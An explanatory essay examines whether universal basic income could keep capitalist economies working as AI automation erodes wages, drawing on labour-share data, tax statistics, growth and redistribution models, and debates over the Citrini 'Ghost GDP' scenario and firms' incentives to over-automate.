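# Whether universal basic income can sustain capitalism when work and consumption are no longer universal

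## Why capitalist economies rely on most people working and buying

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. In 1797, Thomas Paine proposed paying every citizen a lump sum from a tax on inherited land, and in 1967 Martin Luther King Jr. called for a guaranteed income. Much of the current support for UBI is due to artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have both described UBI as a likely response to automation, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.

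Critics argue that UBI would only patch a system built on the assumption that everyone works and buys. In that system, most people get their money from wages, most firms sell to wage earners, and governments collect much of their revenue by taxing work. The critics say that without those wages, governments would lack the money to fund UBI.

Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most of the productive capital and firms produce for profit and sell their output on markets. This definition doesn't require wages or jobs. An economy in which private owners ran robots for profit and employed nobody would still count as capitalist, provided somebody bought the output. Whether capitalism needs general employment therefore depends on how money moves through the economy.

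### The circuit in one small economy

In a hypothetical economy of 110 people, firms make and sell goods worth $1,000 a year. Sixty people work, ten own the firms, and forty do neither. The government taxes all income at 20% and gives the revenue to the forty.

| Group | People | Income before tax | Tax | Transfers | Spent on consumption | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | $600 in wages | $120 | $0 | $460 | $20 |
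| Owners | 10 | $400 in profits | $80 | $0 | $140 | $180 |
| Neither | 40 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Total | 110 | $1,000 | $200 | $200 | $800 | $200 |

In a simple economy, firms pay households $1,000 in wages and profits. Households spend $800 on consumer goods and save $200, which firms use to buy new machines and buildings from one another. Firms therefore take in $1,000, as much as they paid out, and can do the same again next year. Foreign trade, public services and debt would change the amounts, but money would still have to come back to firms as sales.

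Wages do three things in this loop. They distribute purchasing power, since a worker ends up with $8 after tax because a firm wanted the work, and no official had to decide who should get what. They supply firms with customers, as workers buy $460 of the $800 in consumer goods. They also provide most of the tax revenue, $120 of the $200. The forty people without wages then spend that $120, so $580 of the $800 in consumer spending, nearly three-quarters, was first paid as wages.

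This is why automation worries even people who don't object to markets. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) asks who will buy AI products if AI takes away the intended customers' incomes. He complains that people in the industry have no answer.

The owners' $400 profit also needs dividing into two parts, because later arguments about taxing it depend on the difference. Suppose the firms' capital is worth $4,000 and investors will not put money in unless they expect at least 5% a year. That minimum is called the normal return, and here it is $200. The remaining $200 is rent, which in economics means any income above the normal return, for example from market power or a scarce resource, and not just what a tenant pays. In principle, a government can tax rent heavily and the investment will still be worth making, but a tax that cuts into the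 normal return gives investors a reason not to invest.

### How much real economies depend on wages

The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of capital, land and firms. In the small economy the labour share is 60%, which is roughly where the United States used to be. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that the American share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The latest official level is 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers*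 (2026). The share continued to fall in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, which divides labour compensation by the current-dollar value of output.

A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all the income the economy generates. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and the year may become the first since records began in 1929 in which it falls below half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

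Wages still account for about half of American income, so losing most of them would be a far larger change than any since 2001. A falling share does not necessarily mean falling pay, because profits may be growing faster than wages, as they have been. The record lows also do not show that AI is replacing workers, since the decline began decades ago and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among its causes.

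Governments depend on work at least as heavily. The two taxes that fall mainly on work are personal income tax and social security contributions. The table uses 2023 figures from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which covers 38 mostly rich countries. It includes Chile and Colombia because they are unusual.

| | Personal income tax | Social contributions | Corporate income tax | Consumption taxes | All taxes as % of GDP |
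|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Chile | 9.3% | 5.6% | 25.3% | 54.2% | 20.6% |
| Colombia | 7.0% | 7.3% | 32.4% | 39.5% | 22.1% |

(The first four columns are shares of total tax revenue.)

The first two columns add up to 49% of revenue in the average OECD country and 63.5% in the United States. Both sums overstate the share that comes from wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, business earnings and pensions. The OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries. Wages were the largest source in every country, providing over 80% of personal income tax in nine, between 60% and 80% in fifteen, and between 40% and 60% in five. Applying the middle range to the OECD average suggests that direct taxes on employment bring in between 40% and 45% of all revenue. Workers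 also pay some of the consumption tax out of their wages.

Governments also continue to rely on work for revenue. Tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, which the OECD (2025) attributes to higher revenue from labour taxes. However, in most of the countries with data, the share of personal income tax that came from wages fell between 2011 and 2023, while the shares from capital and self-employment grew.

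### What "universal" can mean

Nearly everyone in capitalist societies has depended on wages, even though not everyone has worked. Children do not work, most pensioners have stopped, and at any time some adults are unemployed, ill or looking after relatives. People without a wage mostly live on somebody else's, either within a family or through a state that taxes workers to pay pensions and benefits.

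Buying is closer to universal than working, since everybody needs food and shelter and most people pay for them. But some people spend far more than others. The top 10% of American earners, households with incomes above $250,000 a year, accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's Analytics figures reported by Quartz. American firms therefore rely less on ordinary buyers than their numbers would suggest. They may rely more on a smaller group of well-paid professionals, whose jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

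### The patch argument

The claim that UBI cannot rescue this arrangement has a simple structure:

1. Governments designed transfers for a minority without wages.
2. The money for those transfers comes from the wages of the majority.
3. If machines take over most paid work, the group that needs transfers grows while the wages that fund them shrink.
4. Transfers therefore cannot replace wages in general, and UBI is a transfer.

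In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 3*, Zack Exley gives the example of a software engineer who earns $180,000, pays perhaps $40,000 in federal income tax and spends $120,000. When AI makes her unemployable, the government loses a taxpayer and firms lose a customer at once. Exley argues that if this happens to tens of millions of people, no tax rate will make UBI work under private ownership, and the only stable end point is public ownership.

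Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, makes almost the same diagnosis but recommends the opposite policy. He told Quartz that society must "find a mechanism to get purchasing power into the hands of consumers", and that UBI is the mechanism. He does not mind if machines make all the goods, so long as people have money to buy them. On this view, automation breaks only one part of capitalism, consumers' purchasing power, and UBI restores it while leaving markets and private firms in place. But Ford thinks persuading lawmakers would be "extraordinarily difficult", and that mass unemployment might arrive before AI has generated the wealth to pay for a remedy.

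The disagreement comes down to the second premise. Return to the small economy and let machines replace thirty of the sixty workers, with output still at $1,000. Wages fall to $300 and profits rise to $700. Seventy people now have no wage, and paying each of them the old $5 costs $350. If the money had to come from wages, the scheme would be impossible, because the government could seize every remaining pay packet and still be $50 short. Yet the economy's total income has not changed, and a 35% tax on all of it raises the full $350. (The thirty who lost their jobs are still worse off, on $5 where they used to have $8.)

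So the argument needs a further premise, that governments cannot replace wage taxes with taxes on something else. Premise two is about half right as a description of current practice. Chile and Colombia each get less than 15% of their revenue from personal income tax and social contributions combined, though both also collect much less tax overall than the OECD average. Real UBI plans have sometimes fitted the critics' description better. In 2016, Swiss voters rejected a monthly payment of 2,500 francs per adult. The government had estimated that it would cost 208 billion francs a year and expected about 128 billion of that to come from deductions from people's earnings. A scheme funded this way would fail if far fewer people had paid work, which is the situation its supporters wanted it for.

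Exley supports the missing premise with two claims. Competition between AI-run firms would wipe out the profits that governments hoped to tax, and any remaining profit would leave the loop of payments and spending. Both claims are contestable, and the patch argument depends on both.

Reich treats the source of the money as a choice. The column's remedies include a UBI funded by high taxes on the profits of the biggest corporations, and a sovereign wealth fund that would own half of all AI shares and pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Reich sees a lack of political will as the obstacle.

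### UBI and its near relatives

Part of Exley's case rests on the cost of replacing people's old salaries, which is different from the cost of a UBI. To show the scale of the problem, Exley multiplies 46 million well-paid workers by their average income of $130,000 and gets $6 trillion a year, more than the federal government's revenue of about $4.4 trillion. But a UBI gives an accountant and a construction worker the same amount. Quartz cites an estimate of $3 trillion a year for a UBI of $10,000, so $6 trillion would fund about $20,000 for everybody. Even that enormous sum would leave the accountant far poorer than before, which matters for firms that sell to accountants.

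People often use "UBI" loosely for two other policies. One, a guaranteed minimum income, tops up the income of anyone below a set level and pays nothing to everyone else. If the level is $10,000, somebody who earns $6,000 receives $4,000. In the strictest version, that person ends up with the same income as somebody who earns nothing, so the first $10,000 of earnings doesn't raise a person's total income.

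A negative income tax avoids this by withdrawing the payment gradually. If the full payment is *b*, the tax rate is *t* and a person earns *y*, the government pays *b − ty* when that number is positive and collects the difference when it is negative. With *b* at $10,000 and *t* at 25%, a person who earns $20,000 gets $5,000 and ends up with $25,000. Under a UBI of $10,000 with a 25% tax on earnings, the same person receives $10,000, pays $5,000 in tax and also ends up with $25,000. Someone who earns $80,000 ends up with $70,000 under either policy. The two policies differ in administration and in how large they look in a budget, but they leave people with the same money and the same incentive to earn more.

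In a well-known objection from 2019, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that governments should avoid paying transfers to the people they tax, which is what a UBI does. In the example above, nobody loses money from this overlap, though it adds some paperwork. Acemoglu also worried that a UBI might replace the entire existing welfare system and leave severely ill people without adequate care. That depends on what a government cuts to make room for the payment, which the example does not address.

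When most people have jobs, a guaranteed minimum income needs a far smaller budget than a UBI, because few people qualify. The gap closes as wages disappear. Under full automation, where machines can do every economically valuable task without people, anyone who owned nothing would receive the full amount under all three policies.

### Four separate questions

Exley and Ford are partly answering different questions, and "can UBI sustain capitalism?" contains at least four.

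One question is whether private firms would keep investing and producing if wage earners were no longer their main customers. Another is how people would get incomes, since an economy can produce plenty of goods while most of its people have no money to buy them. In the small economy, output stayed at $1,000 after half the workers lost their jobs, but seventy people would have had nothing without the transfers.

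Funding is a separate problem, because a government may be willing to pay everyone but unable to raise enough money from profits, rents, land or consumption without shrinking what it taxes. Even a payment that a country can easily afford could be cut after an election, during a recession, or because the people who pay for it resist. A 35% tax was enough to support the seventy people, but the ten owners and the thirty remaining workers might not accept it for decades.

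## What happens to wages when machines can do most work

In the small economy, thirty workers lost their jobs while output stayed the same, and total wages fell by half. Machines have been replacing people in particular jobs for two centuries, yet wages in industrial countries are many times higher than they were at the start of that period. The usual explanation is that machines made the remaining human work more valuable. Whether that would continue if machines could do most work depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines.

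### How extra machines can raise wages

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output *Y* for any amount of capital *K* and labour *L*. Start with 100 units of each, and suppose firms compete for both, so that a worker earns what one more worker would add to output and capital earns what one more unit of capital would add. Here are two possible formulas:

- Complements: *Y* = 1 ÷ (0.4/*K* + 0.6/*L*)
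- Substitutes: *Y* = (0.4√*K* + 0.6√*L*)²

The substitutes and complements formulas both give an output of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. They differ in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms respond when one input becomes more expensive relative to the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms react by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The elasticity is 2 in the substitutes formula and 0.5 in the complements formula, and a value of 1 separates substitutes from complements. In the extreme case of perfect substitutes (*Y* = 0.4*K* + 0.6*L*), a machine replaces a worker at a fixed rate however many machines there already are.

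Now quadruple the capital and keep the number of workers the same.

| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Complements | 143 | 122 | 20 | 86% |
| Substitutes | 196 | 84 | 112 | 43% |
| Perfect substitutes | 220 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

How extra capital affects wages depends on whether capital and labor are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, quadrupling the capital doubles wages and halves the owners' income. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to explain this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). A third hammer is not much use to somebody with two hands, so as hammers pile up, they become less valuable and hands become more valuable. If capital and labor are imperfect substitutes, wages still rise, but capital income rises much faster. If they are perfect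 substitutes, all the extra output goes to the owners.

Most evidence indicates that capital and labour are complements in real economies. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. But those studies appeared between 1961 and 2017 and measured machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can run on their own.

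### When a machine takes over the job

Wages do not fall in any row of the table because the firms only bought more of the same machines. Wages can fall when a new kind of machine does work that used to need a person. In the formulas, this changes the weights. If the weight on capital rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the weight on labour falls from 0.6 to 0.3, with 100 units of each as before, output stays at 100 and wages drop from 60 to 30. This is the same shock that hit the small economy.

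How far wages then recover again depends on how easily capital can substitute for labour. Suppose firms respond by increasing their capital to 400. If labour and capital are complements, wages recover to 133, which is more than the 122 they would have reached without the new machines. If they are substitutes, wages recover only to 51. So automation can hurt workers at first but leave them better off later if important work remains for people and firms build new capital quickly.

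Under full automation, no work remains that only people can do. A firm would not pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. If the machine costs $20,000 a year to run, the wage cannot exceed $20,000. If that cost falls to $2,000, so does the highest possible wage, however rich the economy has become.

### Whether owners of capital could receive everything

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would push capital's share of income towards 100%. In developed countries that share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. They think this is because when the rich built more capital, they drove down the return on it and raised other people's wages. Once robots and computers can do everything, extra machines stay useful without extra people, so building more capital no longer has this effect. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen. They also accept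 that if AI leaves people essential for some important goods and services, demand for workers could soar and labour's share could rise.

The capital share matters because people own capital so unequally. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares. Trammell and Patel measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. They suggest it might reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if the rich did not save more or earn better returns than everyone else. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

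The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. (The title refers to Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments redistribute it.) Albrecht sees two ways for the labour share to fall to zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or workers could still earn something while capital grew without limit and made their earnings negligible by comparison. The second would require an elasticity above 1 and a return on new capital that stayed high enough to attract investment forever.

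Investors must earn enough to make waiting worthwhile, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year, and to cover the value their machines lose. In the substitutes formula, another unit of capital initially adds 0.40 units a year to output, a return of 40%. That return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 16%. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware might plausibly lose 30% of its value each year, mainly because better hardware makes it obsolete. Investors who also want 3% for waiting then need a return of 33%. They would stop adding to the capital stock once it had roughly doubled, and workers would still receive about 51% of income. If machines lost only 5% a year and investors wanted 5% for waiting, they would need a return of only 10%. The actual return would always exceed that, so capital would keep growing and the labour share would shrink towards zero. Total wages would still rise, but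 far more slowly than profits.

This reply is a stronger argument against reaching the end point quickly than against the end point itself. Trammell and Patel discuss full automation, which by definition makes machines perfect substitutes for labor. Obsolescence may also be less of a barrier than the example suggests. A chip loses value largely because the same money will buy a better chip next year, so the amount of work machines can do may keep growing after their total value has levelled off. But Albrecht is right that an economy could spend decades with a capital share of 60% or 70%, and wages would still matter a great deal during that time. A tax that discouraged investment could lower those wages, which is why he also rejects the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend.

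Even under full automation, people might pay extra for a human waiter, teacher or musician. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero anyway, though it could also settle below 5%, or stay higher only because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums. If the share fell to zero, inheritance might matter more and influence over the future might be concentrated among fewer people. The essay argues that the other two outcomes would do little to change these effects.

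### A smaller share of a larger economy

Workers' total income depends on the size of the economy as well as on the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, illustrates this in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*. He supposes that without AI, output per person would grow at 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy after ten years is 34% larger than it would otherwise have been. Workers could then have the same total income with a share of only 45%, since 45% of 1.34 is about 60%. If growth is 10%, the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI, and a share of 28% is enough.

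If the share falls further than that, a transfer can make up the difference. With growth *g* and a labour share *s* after ten years, the transfer needed, as a fraction of GDP, is

0.60 × (1.02 ÷ (1 + *g*))¹⁰ − *s*

Tabarrok calculates it for three views of AI. The pessimistic view follows Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace people profitably in only a few tasks. On the optimistic view, AI also creates new tasks for people and makes them more productive. The third view, which follows Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, combines very fast growth with the loss of three-quarters of labour income. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for an economy with no labour income.

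| | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |
| No labour income | 10% | 0% | 28% of GDP |

The 5.3% figure surprised Tabarrok, and it is small for a world in which workers get less than a quarter of income. The 28% figure is more than American governments now collect in all taxes combined. But after paying for it, owners would still have nearly four times as much as they would have earned without AI. The sum also replaces wages before tax, so it includes the taxes workers would have paid.

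The amount depends on the transfer's purpose. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, for about 340 million people. After ten years of 10% annual growth in GDP per person, 28% of GDP would pay every adult and child roughly $65,000 a year at today's prices. A UBI of $10,000 would by then cost about 4% of GDP. The larger payment would replace what workers had lost as a group but not individually, since a family of four would receive $260,000 and a single software engineer $65,000.

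Growth and timing matter even more. With no labour income and growth of 5%, the transfer would have to be 45% of GDP, and at 2% it would be the full 60%. If wages disappeared after three years of 10% growth rather than ten years, the transfer would be 48%. This supports Ford's fear that mass unemployment might arrive before the wealth to pay for a remedy. Tabarrok accepts the point about growth and says redistribution would be very difficult if AI sharply cut the labour share while growth stayed ordinary.

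### Gains and losses among workers

Tabarrok's calculation treats workers as one group, so a nurse's pay rise can cancel out an accountant's pay cut. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) separates workers who are exposed to AI from those who are not. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that Amodei runs.

Korinek and colleagues model the economy as a large collection of tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, because faster contract review doesn't help much if nobody can build the house. In the model, AI takes over tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of workers. People who lose those jobs look for work elsewhere, which takes time.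 The paper gives three scenarios for 2030 without attaching probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| *Compared with no AI:* | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
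| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025. Total labour income hardly changes, because 45% of an economy that is 32% larger is almost the same amount as 60% of the economy without AI. On Tabarrok's measure, no transfer is necessary. But cognitive workers lose 31% of their combined pay, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Restoring that pay would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say that no country has ever made transfers of this size in response to technological change.

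In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) finds this too gloomy. He points out that over ten years, much of the adjustment would happen without anybody changing careers, because accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also help workers by taxing consumption more and labour less. As precedents for rapid compensation, he cites American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slave owners after abolition, which cost about 5%. Both are well short of 9%, and neither lasted. His argument about retirement is stronger, but gradual retirement would do little to help a 45-year-old accountant.

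The extreme scenario also has plenty of well-paid work in other occupations, which suggests a different use for the money. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to spend the money on new jobs in care, education and public services, and to prioritize full employment over cash payments. That would help only while those jobs still needed people.

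These scenarios depend heavily on how quickly investors supply new capital, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume because nobody has measured it. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.7% higher than without AI, but they would be 9.2% lower if capital responded slowly and 30% higher if investors supplied as much as firms wanted at the usual return. As in the example with changed weights, workers gain from automation when firms can quickly build the capital that makes the remaining human work more valuable.

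The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the jobs of nurses and electricians are assumed to be safe. It also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which puts others out of work. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed a draft regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data.

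### What employment data show so far

American white-collar hiring shows the clearest sign of trouble. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than they would have expected from its earlier growth. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that firms were failing to hire people, not laying them off.

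The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a projection based on growth from 2005 to 2019, so it depends on whether that growth would have continued without AI. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on a projection, but it may have other causes. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge hiring boom during the pandemic. Their figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. But those industries may also have hired the most junior workers during the boom, in which case some of the drop would have happened without AI.

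Young graduates have also struggled by other measures. The United States Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment among all recent graduates is above 5% and higher than in the workforce as a whole, which had not happened for over three decades, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*. But the foundation also points to a much older problem, that the number of graduates has grown faster than the number of highly skilled jobs.

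Pay may be changing before employment does. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to identify the occupations where AI use is highest. They compared pay and employment in those occupations with others before and after 2023. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the high-use occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. The lowest earners saw the largest declines, while top earners showed no significant change. This doesn't fit the common view that AI mainly threatens well-paid professionals. It is a single finding from an investment firm, Apollo Global Management, and needs confirmation. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

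Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects in national data as muted so far. They think this may be because AI's effect on work will stay small, or because a much larger change has only just begun. Current data cannot show which is right, because almost all of the difference between the three scenarios in their model appears after 2027.

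## Whether replacing workers destroys firms' customers

So far, the small economy has kept selling $1,000 of goods a year after machines replaced thirty of its workers. Many people doubt that it could, because those workers were also customers.

The answer depends on people's propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that they spend. In the small economy, workers spend about 96 cents of each dollar they have after tax, and owners spend 44 cents. The layoffs move $300 a year from wages to profits. If everyone keeps their old spending habits and the tax stays at 20%, the remaining workers spend $230, the owners $245 and the people without wages $200. Consumer spending therefore falls from $800 to $675. Firms can sell everything at the old prices only if they buy $325 of machines and buildings from one another instead of $200. Otherwise, $125 of goods will go unsold at those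 prices.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, this worry helped to move share prices. Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the crisis in Citrini's memo reinforces itself. Firms lay off white-collar workers to raise profit margins and spend the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. The former employees cut their spending, and some default on their mortgages. Output still looks healthy in the statistics, but the income from it goes to the owners of computing power, not to ordinary shoppers. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP". Shares in companies the memo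 named, including DoorDash and Blackstone, fell sharply the day after it appeared. This may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026).

Most of the economists and commentators who replied to the memo thought it left out the people who gain. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, imagines two married nurses who keep their jobs while AI makes their insurance, holidays and house purchase cheaper. They spend the savings on a renovation or a longer summer camp for their children, which creates work elsewhere. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, makes the same point about prices and cannot think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry caused a general crisis. Barro also argues that the memo contradicts itself by claiming that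 firms and consumers adopt AI because it saves them so much money, but that only the shareholders of AI companies benefit.

This is a good reply to Citrini's scenario, because at 10.2% unemployment nearly nine in ten workers still have jobs. It also fits the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which cognitive workers lose much of their pay but other workers gain about as much. But it would not hold under full automation, because the nurses would have no wages either.

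Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there would be no such problem, because rapid progress would bring new products so attractive that people would spend even while prices were falling. This addresses the fear that people would hoard their money, but people with no income cannot buy the new products, however attractive.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a more technical reply by Frank Flight. According to Lichtenberg, Flight argues that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and owners never spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Flight also argues that layoffs have a natural limit, because replacing white-collar workers quickly would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Flight cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers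 over a year as evidence that no collapse was under way. The white-collar employment figures from November are less reassuring.

Lichtenberg also reports a partial defence of Citrini based on what the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause, a period in late 18th- and early 19th-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The pause gives reason to worry about wages, but it is a poor precedent for a shortage of customers, because British firms kept finding buyers for their growing output.

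### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why sensible firms might keep laying off workers even if the layoffs ruined their own market. A firm that automates keeps all the savings, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Their model has *N* identical firms in one sector. For each task, a firm can pay a worker a wage *w* or pay *c* for AI, so automating the task saves

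*s* = *w* − *c*

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, through new work or transfers. For each automated task, the sector therefore loses sales worth

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/*N* of this loss. What eventually stops it is the cost of fitting AI into the business. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once a firm has automated a fraction α of its work, fitting AI to the next task costs *k*α. The firm carries on until the next task would add nothing to its profit:

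*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, which gives α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms jointly chose one rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with very many firms, in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is $100 per task, automating a task saves $70 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. A firm with thousands of competitors bears almost none of that $35, so it automates until the cost of fitting AI to another task reaches $70. If the firms decided together, they would stop at $35, so they automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

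The table shows how competition changes the result when *k* is $100.

| Number of firms | Work automated | Change in profit per $100 of original wages | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | 36.8% |
| 10 | 66.5% | +$1.16 | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 49% |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, so it chooses the cooperative rate. With very many firms, competition leaves profits exactly where they would have been without AI, and workers lose about half their income.

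Foreseeing the loss of customers doesn't stop firms from replacing workers, because a firm's best rate of replacement doesn't depend on what its rivals do. If it replaces fewer workers, it still loses sales when its rivals lay people off, and it gives up the savings from its own layoffs.

The trap depends on how cheap AI is. Suppose fitting AI into the business costs nothing, but AI costs $80 per task, so that automating a task saves $20 and destroys $35 of sales. With many competitors, every firm automates everything, and each loses $15 per task. If AI costs $30 per task instead, the saving rises to $70, which is more than the lost sales, and the firms would choose full automation even if they decided together. In this model, the trap hurts firms most when AI is only slightly cheaper than people, and it disappears once AI is very cheap and easy to install. It therefore describes the transition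 to full automation better than the end point.

### Which policies would change the firms' decision

Suppose the government now pays everybody a UBI out of general revenue. People spend part of it, so every firm sells more and is richer. But this doesn't change a firm's decision about whether to automate one more task. The firm still saves $70 and loses the same amount of sales, because the worker gets the UBI with or without the job.

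Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this result applies to the payment they modelled, not necessarily to all UBI designs. Wage insurance, which pays only people who have lost work, would raise η and so reduce lost sales. They also note that a UBI could attract new firms by raising profits, and more competition would widen the gap. In the example, though, going from ten firms to thousands adds only 3.5 percentage points.

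The model does not support the critics' claim that UBI cannot replace the customers firms lose. In the model, the payment raises every firm's sales but does not slow layoffs. The model also leaves out who pays for the UBI, and a real government would have to take the money from somebody.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If automating another task adds $10 to profit, a 40% tax leaves the firm with $6, so it will still automate. The rate of automation that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after tax.

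Worker shareholding reduces automation slightly. If workers receive part of all firms' profits and spend some of it in the sector, layoffs that reduce total profits also reduce that spending, so the firm responsible loses a little more of its own sales. In the formula, a profit share ε replaces *N* with *N* − λε(*N* − 1), so each firm acts as if it had fewer competitors. With ten firms, giving workers all the profits lowers automation from 66.5% to 63.6%, and with very many firms it makes no difference. Firms would not share profits voluntarily for this purpose, because with ten firms, each dollar a firm paid out would bring back only 5 cents in sales.

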